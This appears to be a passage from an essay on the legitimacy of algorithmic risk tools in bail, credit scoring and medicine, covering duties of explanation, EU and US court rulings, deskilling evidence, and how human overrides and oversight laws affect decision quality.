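Lazar thinks an explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether a system is legitimate. That doesn't require every technical detail, and the explanation can often describe the system as a whole instead of each decision. He thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and that someone often has no valid complaint of his own if the decision about him was justified. A county could therefore do most of what he asks by publishing the facts its bail tool uses, the data behind it and the name of whoever chose the cut-off. But a man in jail first needs to know whether the decision about *him* was justified, and he may not be able to learn that from a description of the whole system.

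The philosopher John Tasioulas is more concerned with how officials treat the individual. His paper *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* begins with Plato's description of two kinds of doctor. One hurries between enslaved patients, prescribing by trial and error without explaining or listening. The other treats free citizens, discusses the illness with the patient and his friends, learns from what they tell him, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

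Tasioulas uses the contrast to reject the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's view that only results matter. Volokh argues that software could replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as a human judge's. Tasioulas replies that the rule of law also requires respect for people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on their conclusions. Lawmakers should therefore publish clear, stable rules in advance, and officials should apply them, so that people can rely on the law when they plan their lives.

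Tasioulas is writing about software that replaces appeal judges, so not everything he says applies to a bail score. A published checklist may respect defendants' autonomy better than a judge's hunch, because a man who knows that each missed hearing will count against him has one more reason to turn up. But he can't change his age, and a secret score doesn't help him plan.

Plato's free doctor also asks questions because his patients know things he doesn't. Explaining a decision to the person it affects gives that person a chance to correct it, so explanation can improve accuracy as well as show respect.

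### Are judges any easier to understand?

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues suspected a double standard. They argued that critics expect unrealistic transparency from algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge can't observe everything that influences her, and she may think of her reasons only after she has decided.

Lazar answers that an institution can explain a decision without examining anyone's private motives. It can show what evidence the judge used, what procedure she followed, what rationale she gave and whether she treated similar people alike. He thinks institutions could in principle provide the same information about an algorithm. This is a good answer to the claim that human decisions can't be explained, but it also means conceding that an algorithm needn't be more transparent than a judge.

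A human judge's explanation can conceal how much the outcome depended on which judge heard the case. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, which officials allocated to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Both could have written a sensible explanation in every case, but an applicant refused by the first judge wouldn't have learned from it that he would probably have won before the second. A fixed formula avoids this inconsistency, though it may repeat the same error in every similar case.

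The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues for a right to a good decision rather than a right to a human one. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, quotes his proposal for a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that also protects due process, privacy and equality. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it rates at 30% later miss court. Huq's position doesn't by itself justify replacing explanation with accuracy, because due process may require that people have the information they need to contest a decision.

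People who demand reasons for a decision usually want what Cox calls an *aligned explanation*, which both justifies the decision and accurately describes how the decision-maker reached it. Cox argues that even an honest, capable judge often can't give one, because she is sometimes uncertain what she *ought* to do, and knowing more facts wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

A judge might think it 60% likely that she ought to jail a petty thief before his trial. Jailing him wrongly would be a serious injustice, which she counts as 10, and she counts releasing him wrongly as 2. The expected wrong is 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she jails him and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she releases him, so it is reasonable to let him go. Her written order will probably set out the arguments for release as if they had convinced her, without mentioning that she thought they were probably mistaken.

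Cox thinks the same uncertainty undermines the claim that machines make better decisions, since that claim assumes we know what a better decision is. Engineers usually have to give a machine its objective in advance, which settles what counts as better for every case. Cox would rather ask how many cases a single answer should cover. A legislature that fixes a bail cut-off decides the question for thousands of defendants, while a judge can reconsider it for each one. Cox doesn't claim to know which is better in general, but suggests that the point of courts may be to confront hard cases rather than avoid them.

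The doubt about aligned explanations is stronger for legal rulings than for forecasts. If a judge's stated reasons are good in law, a higher court can uphold her order whatever she was privately thinking. But a 40% risk score is worth believing only if a tested formula produced it from correct facts. If the facts were wrong, a plausible story about why the man might be dangerous doesn't make the score reliable. So an explanation of a forecast must match the actual calculation, which a court can record much more exactly than a judge can record her thoughts.

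### What courts have required

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a defendant's COMPAS score at sentencing, but required that such scores come with written warnings about the tool's limits. As Cox notes, the court acknowledged that the developer had cited trade secrecy and did not disclose how it calculated the scores.

The compromise is reasonable if the score is only one piece of evidence among many, but it works less well if judges treat the score as decisive. A judge may learn from a general warning that the tool can be wrong, but the warning doesn't help her see whether it is wrong about the defendant before her, or make her less likely to be blamed for disagreeing with the tool.

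The European court directly addressed advice that binds in practice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is "based solely on automated processing". The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. People can also ask whoever makes such a decision for "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA argued that it didn't make decisions.

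The court disagreed, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that companies could otherwise get around the law by treating the score as mere preparation. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read the rule as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it.

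This comes close to making *de facto* binding force a legal test. The court judged SCHUFA's score by how lenders used it, even though SCHUFA did not issue the refusal itself. But the test depends on evidence about that use. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

Evidence that officials agree with an algorithm doesn't show that they rely on it. In Dane County, judges mostly agreed with the tool's recommendation even when they hadn't seen it. To know whether an official draws strongly on a score, we need to know what she would have done without it.

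In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit-scoring case, the European court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers and decides how much she may see.

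The EU may change parts of this law. By early October 2026, its member states had agreed on a negotiating position that would simplify some duties to inform people in "low risk" situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The European Parliament hadn't yet agreed on its position, so the changes were not law. Being refused credit is a serious matter for the applicant, but whether the simpler duties would apply to it could depend on how the final text defines low risk.

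### Can accuracy replace reasons?

Most of us would choose a medicine that works better over one that doctors can explain better. In 2019, the bioethicist Alex John London used cases like this to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Lazar accepts the point for medicine, where researchers can test a treatment in trials and patients generally have good reason to trust that their doctors want them to recover. He thinks these conditions are often missing when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. He says nobody could conceivably run a randomised trial of a tool for predicting a defendant's behaviour.

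Researchers in Dane County ran a randomised trial of a bail tool, but the trial couldn't show whether a particular man in jail would have come to court if released. A patient who gets worse can tell his doctor and stop taking the medicine, but a man whom the court wrongly detains never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong. He can challenge only the reasoning behind it.

A defendant also can't rely on the tool's average accuracy. A tool might be right in 800 of 1,000 cases overall, but in only 25 of the 50 where the file contains a serious error, such as another man's conviction. The court could truthfully report that the tool is 80% accurate, even though it is right only half the time for defendants with faulty files. A defendant needs to see the facts the tool counted to find out whether he is one of the 50.

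A defendant who can see the facts in his file may still be unable to contest his score. Suppose he scores 15 points on a scale like Kentucky's, where 14 or more means high risk and each missed hearing adds 2, but one of the missed hearings in his file was somebody else's. If he knows the weights, he can show that his true score is 13, which makes him a moderate risk and entitles him to a recommendation of release. If the weights are secret, he can prove that the file is wrong but not that the error changed his risk level.

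A complex model has no short list of weights, but the court can correct an error in the defendant's file, run the model again and tell him whether the result changes. Lazar recommends a similar method, the *counterfactual explanation*, for checking whether a system treats like cases alike. It varies one fact, such as a defendant's race, and holds the other relevant facts constant. Lazar also wants explanations to show whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the outcome. If a defendant is in jail because of a one-month difference in his age, both he and the judge should know that.

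Neither method shows that the model should use a particular fact. To judge that, the defendant still needs evidence that the model is accurate, preferably from tests on people like him. Explanation can't replace accuracy, because a court could clearly explain that it jailed someone based on his horoscope, even though horoscopes don't predict crime.

A court could insist on a tool simple enough for anyone to check, but the New York simulation suggests that this would give up some of the gains. If a simple tool would spare 80 people from needless jail and a complex one would spare 100, choosing the simple tool would mean jailing the other 20 needlessly. That would be hard to justify to them if rerunning the complex model gave everyone an adequate way to find its mistakes. It would be easier to justify if the complex model's errors were impossible to detect, because nobody could then be confident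 that the 20 would really have been better off under it.

How much explanation a person needs also depends on what is at stake for him. If a tool only decides which defendants receive a reminder call, published test results are probably enough, because the worst mistakes are a wasted call or a missed reminder. For larger decisions that a court or company can't explain one by one, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests publishing stable principles for the whole system, sending short letters with reasons when the consequences are significant, and letting people ask for a second look. Abiri's concern is public acceptance, but the letter and the second look would also help a defendant catch a mistake.

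The court should give a defendant facing jail the facts the tool used, a way to find out whether correcting them changes the result, and evidence that the tool works for people like him. It should also name an official who can change the decision and who will answer for leaving it as it is. The tool's accuracy is no substitute for these, because he needs them to check whether its good record holds in his own case. If the vendor won't allow this disclosure, the court shouldn't let the tool's score determine whether he goes to jail.

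## What does human agency lose by deferring, and does a right to override preserve it?

An official who can change a decision protects defendants only if she still considers their cases. Suppose a court lets every defendant check and correct the facts behind his score, but the judge accepts all the tool's recommendations, most of which are right. Something may still be missing. Raz's theory allows for this through its independence condition, which holds that authority is justified only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself.

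### When deciding for yourself matters more

According to *The Service Conception*, the condition's main purpose is to protect autonomy, which for Raz means that people partly create their own lives. By choosing their projects, commitments and relationships, they also help to define what is valuable for them. A patient, for example, may have to choose between an operation with lasting side effects and years of anxious monitoring. Software might predict from earlier patients' answers which option he would regret less. Even if it predicted this better than he could, he would have good reason to choose for himself, because how he lives with an illness is partly up to him.

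The radiologist who reads his scan has no such reason. The tumour is either there or not, and the patient gains nothing if she finds it without help.

A bail judge is more like the radiologist. She may regard careful judgment as part of who she is, but her mistakes harm other people. If deciding alone leads her to wrongly jail five more people a year, she can't justify this to them by saying she wanted to make up her own mind. An official who decides about others therefore can't invoke the independence condition for her own sake.

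A judge may be able to defend using her own judgment for the sake of the people she judges. A victim wants the offender's own apology, even if a friend could write a better one, because an apology is worth little unless the person who did wrong means it. Sentencing is partly similar, because a sentence expresses blame, and a judge who reads out a computer's choice without forming any view of the crime isn't really blaming anyone. Cyr's claim that some choices need a responsible moral agent is therefore plausible for sentencing. It is weaker for bail, where no court has yet convicted the defendant and much of the decision is a forecast.

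The condition also requires weighing one value against another, so it can't protect human judgment however much harm results. If a tool would save one person in 1,000 from wrongful jailing, a county could reasonably leave the decision to judges. If it would save 100 in 1,000, having a person decide would need to be extremely valuable to justify keeping the judges, and the 100 people wrongly jailed would probably disagree that it was.

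### What the judge loses

Raz distinguishes *conforming* to a reason, which means doing what it supports, from *complying* with it, which also means understanding the reason and acting because of it. A judge who follows a binding recommendation to detain a dangerous man conforms to the reasons for detaining him but doesn't comply with them, because she is acting on the recommendation instead of her own view of the danger. As *The Service Conception* points out, this is what pre-emption normally involves.

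Conformity may not be enough when the state uses its power over someone. McCann (2023) argues in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* that when a legislature leaves a decision to an official's discretion, it expects her to commit herself to the result, knowing what it will do to the person affected. The people who design a tool make policy choices without seeing these effects, and the officials who see them may rely on the tool instead of taking responsibility, in which case the state can lock someone up without any official having personally concluded that it should.

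But caring about the consequences doesn't always improve a decision. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant was arrested for serious violence, perhaps because the danger was vivid to them.

A follower of Raz can also deny that a judge gives up her agency by deferring. *The Service Conception* quotes his remark that people can be "wisely exercising" their autonomy when they recognise that they would do best to follow someone else. In an early paper, he held that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgment of what should be done, all things considered. He thought authority was compatible with this because "all things" includes reasons not to rely on one's own view of the case. A judge who studies her record, finds that her overrides make things worse and resolves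 to follow the tool has used her judgment well. Similarly, a woman who keeps a promise she now regrets still acts for her own reasons.

This defends that judge well, but not one who follows the tool only because it is the default. It also depends on a deferring judge being able to keep checking whether deference is wise. If she studied the evidence six years ago, and the vendor has changed the formula and she has made no decisions on her own since, she may no longer be able to tell.

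### What the defendant and the public lose

At a bail hearing, a lawyer explains that her client started a job last week and that his sister will drive him to court. The defendant has some influence over what happens to him if the judge takes this into account, but the hearing is a formality if the judge will follow the tool whatever anybody says. McCann notes that Canadian courts decide whether an official had a closed mind by asking whether any argument to her would have been futile. When a tool has *de facto* binding force, an argument would often be futile unless it corrected a fact that the tool uses.

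One reply is that a defendant subject to a judge's whims isn't free either. The asylum judge who admitted 5% of applicants probably heard many good arguments that made no difference. Under a published points system, a defendant can at least find out what will count against him, and he doesn't have to be likeable to benefit from it.

This reply shows that having a human decide doesn't guarantee a worthwhile hearing, but not that hearings are worthless. A court can stop a judge from acting on whim and still require her to respond to relevant evidence. If the tool's recommendation binds her regardless of what the defendant says, it protects him from her prejudices but also prevents her from acting on the good reasons he gives.

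In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher considers what citizens in general could lose. He starts from the view that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedures behind them. Algorithms may produce better decisions but make it harder for people to do either. His argument builds on Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Danaher doubts that societies can simply refuse to use such systems, since their benefits are real, but he also doubts that human reviewers would always understand them well enough to solve the problem.

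The public may also become less able to revise its rules. Legislatures often leave terms vague because they can't foresee every case, and McCann argues that officials then develop the meaning as they apply the law. For example, one judge might treat caring for a sick parent as a strong reason for release, another might disagree, and over time the courts could work out an answer. An algorithm applies whatever answer its designers built in. Automation doesn't cause this loss when a rule leaves nothing to interpret, as in McCann's example of the lottery that British Columbia uses to allocate moose-hunting permits.

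A simple, published tool could also give the public more control. A legislature can change the cut-off on a points scale much more easily than the habits of several hundred judges, and in Kentucky a single statute changed bail decisions substantially. Danaher's worry is more serious for a model that is complex or secret, or that officially only advises. Citizens are unlikely to demand changes to a tool if they don't know that officials treat its advice as a rule.

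### How deference changes the comparison

Suppose a judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly by herself and would decide 78 correctly by following the tool. After following it for several years, she is out of practice and would decide only 64 correctly by herself. The tool's advantage over her has grown from 8 cases to 14, although the tool hasn't improved. By Raz's test, she now has a stronger reason to defer, because deferring has weakened her own judgment.

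Loss of skill can give the tool authority it didn't have before. If a court discourages overrides, a skilled judge gets less practice, and her good overrides might fall, say, from 65 in 100 to 45. Her overrides would then do more harm than good, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and she would have reason to follow the tool every time.

Some evidence of such an effect comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen, and numerous trials have shown that this helps doctors find more adenomas, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI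 performed without it.

Their study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies by experienced doctors at several centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or large.

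The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Changes in the patients' age or sex are a less likely explanation, because the association with AI remained when the researchers accounted for both.

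Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have just paid less attention when the software was absent, without losing any skill. A few weeks without it might have restored their attention. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to judges, because a judge who rarely learns whether her forecasts were right may have less skill to lose.

Losing some skill can be acceptable in exchange for a better tool. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 4 percentage points when it is on, and routine use of it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. A clinic would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 60% of colonoscopies. At exactly 60%, the effects would cancel out, with 24 more detections in the 600 of every 1,000 colonoscopies that used AI and 24 fewer in the other 400. But a patient whose clinic has no AI, or whose doctor's software has failed, would still be worse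 off.

A court deciding whether to keep a tool should compare it with judges who have stayed in practice. Otherwise, it counts the skill that judges lost by deferring as an advantage of the tool. In the example, the real gain is 8 cases in 100, not 14. But the judge has to decide tomorrow's cases with the skill she has now, so it may be right for her to defer even if the court should never have let her skill decline. If every judge has deferred for years, the court has no recent unaided decisions for either comparison.

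### Does the final say improve decisions?

An official who keeps the right to override is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of this idea. It pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

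The differences here are given as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread in results. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When the AI alone was better than people alone, as with an official advised by a more accurate tool, the combination did worse than the AI by a larger margin (*g* = −0.54). When people alone were better, the combination beat both.

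One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. An earlier example showed that an inaccurate judge may still be good at choosing when to override, but these results suggest that such judges are uncommon. People judging the hotel reviews still gained 14 of the 18 percentage points they could have gained by always following the AI.

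The experiments may underestimate what experienced officials can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind this analysis. A typical study gave people one session, about 30 trials and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people working with AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), but neither result was clearly different from zero. When people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31).

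None of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so feedback may not be the cause. But if Berger and colleagues are right that feedback helps people learn when to trust an AI, bail judges are poorly placed to learn this, because they get no feedback on the people they jail and may get none on the people they release.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that newer AI hasn't removed the problem. Their analysis covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results bear on the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 at each stage. The analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based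 aids, so it provides little evidence about bail scores, but it makes the earlier result harder to blame on outdated technology.

### Laws that keep a human in charge

In Canadian administrative law, an official *fetters* her discretion if she treats a guideline or another person's view as settling a decision the legislature left to her. A tool's *de facto* binding force can therefore be a legal fault even when its advice is right. McCann thinks a failure to exercise discretion would be open to criticism even if a tool were accurate and had equal error rates for every group.

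Canadian courts have faced a similar problem with tribunals whose members discuss draft decisions to keep them consistent. The courts allow these meetings only if they are voluntary, nobody records who attends, the discussion sticks to law and policy, and the members who heard the case make the decision. McCann infers that an agency shouldn't make officials use an algorithm unless the legislature has told it to, and that it shouldn't demand a pace of work they can manage only by relying on one. The bail court in the first section, where the judge has a few minutes for each defendant, might well fail the second condition.

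McCann's example of an acceptable use is an animal shelter where software recommends whether to let an applicant adopt a dog. An employee looks at whatever the software has highlighted, checks the rest of the form for any reason to disagree, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks she has exercised discretion. That seems right if she would have noticed a bad recommendation. Her manager could test this by adding 20 invented applications with obviously wrong advice. Catching 18 would show that she really checks the recommendations, whereas catching only three would show that she mostly just approves them. A court could test its judges the same way in training exercises.

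Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a later law has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and some work in courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

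Article 14 is more realistic than a right to override alone, since it accounts for automation bias and requires systems that people can understand. But being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the article sets no specific test of whether human intervention improves decisions.

Green (2021) thinks this is a general weakness of such rules. He surveyed about 40 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies legitimise faulty tools. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that an official has the final say, even if she has no realistic chance of correcting the software's mistakes.

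Some people can oversee algorithms, since one in ten of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied improved on the tool. But it is reasonable not to rely on untested oversight. Green would require agencies to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve these justifications democratically before an agency could adopt the tool. This process also addresses Danaher's concern better than an override can, because a judge who rejects a recommendation may help one defendant but doesn't give citizens any control over the tool.

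### Four ways to divide the decision

A court, hospital or company could let officials override a tool freely, require written reasons for overrides, or allow them only when based on facts the tool lacks. It could also automate the decision and let people appeal to a human. The table compares these four arrangements for cases where the tool is more accurate than most officials. Its entries on accuracy are inferred from the evidence above, not from a trial of all four.

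| Arrangement | Accuracy | Responsibility | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Usually better than the official alone, worse than the tool | The official's, though she can blame the tool | Lasts only if she keeps forming her own view |
| Override with written reasons | Probably closer to the tool's | Clearer, because there is a record of why she disagreed | Some practice, mostly in cases of disagreement |
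| Override limited to facts the tool lacks | Could be better than either alone | The official's for the facts, the institution's for the formula | Keeps fact-finding but weakens forecasting |
| Automation with human appeal | The tool's, changed slightly by appeals | The institution's, and the appeal official's in cases she hears | Few people practise, and only on contested cases |

An unrestricted right to override is the best arrangement for officials who know when to disagree with the tool. Giving most other officials that right reduces accuracy somewhat and doesn't guarantee that they think about the case. An official who accepts every recommendation may be formally responsible for decisions without having judged any of the cases.

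Requiring written reasons should discourage careless overrides, and supervisors can later check which kinds of reasons turned out to be good. But it also discourages good overrides, because disagreeing with the algorithm then takes more work than agreeing. A court could reduce this imbalance by also asking judges for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agree. It would also have to reject empty reasons, such as the bare "flight risk" that Kentucky accepted.

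If a judge may override the tool only because of facts it lacks, she supplies facts and the formula combines them. She could correct for the hearing missed because of a snowstorm, but she couldn't raise a man's risk because he seemed shifty. Some evidence supports dividing work this way. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave people and AI separate parts of a task. On average, the combination did better than either alone, but with so few results this could easily be chance. Their newer analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the finding was exploratory and doesn't establish that the division caused the improvement.

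Such a rule needs a strict definition of a fact, or officials will present their hunches as facts. A parole board that thinks a prisoner has "turned a corner" should have to name something another person could check, such as a completed treatment programme, and confirm that the tool hasn't already counted it. The rule should apply only to the estimate of risk. When deciding how much risk justifies jail, the judge could still consider that a defendant cares for two small children.

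Full automation at least makes it clear that the tool decides, so the institution has to defend the tool and can't claim that a judge considered each case. But appeals to a judge may correct less than people expect. Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and makes 200 mistakes. It wrongly jails 120 of the 300 people it jails, and it releases 80 who should have been jailed. Half of those in jail appeal. A judge releases 30 of the 60 who were wrongly jailed, but also 20 of the 90 who were rightly jailed, so the number of mistakes falls only from 200 to 190. No defendant will appeal his own mistaken release, and 60 wrongly jailed people never ask for a review, perhaps because they don't know they can or have no lawyer. Those who do appeal may wait in jail until a judge hears them.

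For bail, an override limited to new facts seems the best of the four for handling risk, provided that the judge still decides how much risk is too much. It wouldn't by itself keep her forecasting skills in practice, so the court could ask her to write down her own estimate before she sees the tool's. This would take a few minutes per case and show the court how far her judgment still differs from the tool's. She might become too attached to her first estimate, but she couldn't use it to override the tool without a new fact.

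Alternatively, the court could turn the tool off in a random tenth of cases. If judges make 250 mistakes per 1,000 cases on their own and 200 when they follow the tool, this would add about five mistakes per 1,000 cases. Turning the tool off would provide a better comparison than written estimates, because the court could see what happened after unaided decisions. But some of those five mistakes might put harmless people in jail, so the court should try the written estimates first.
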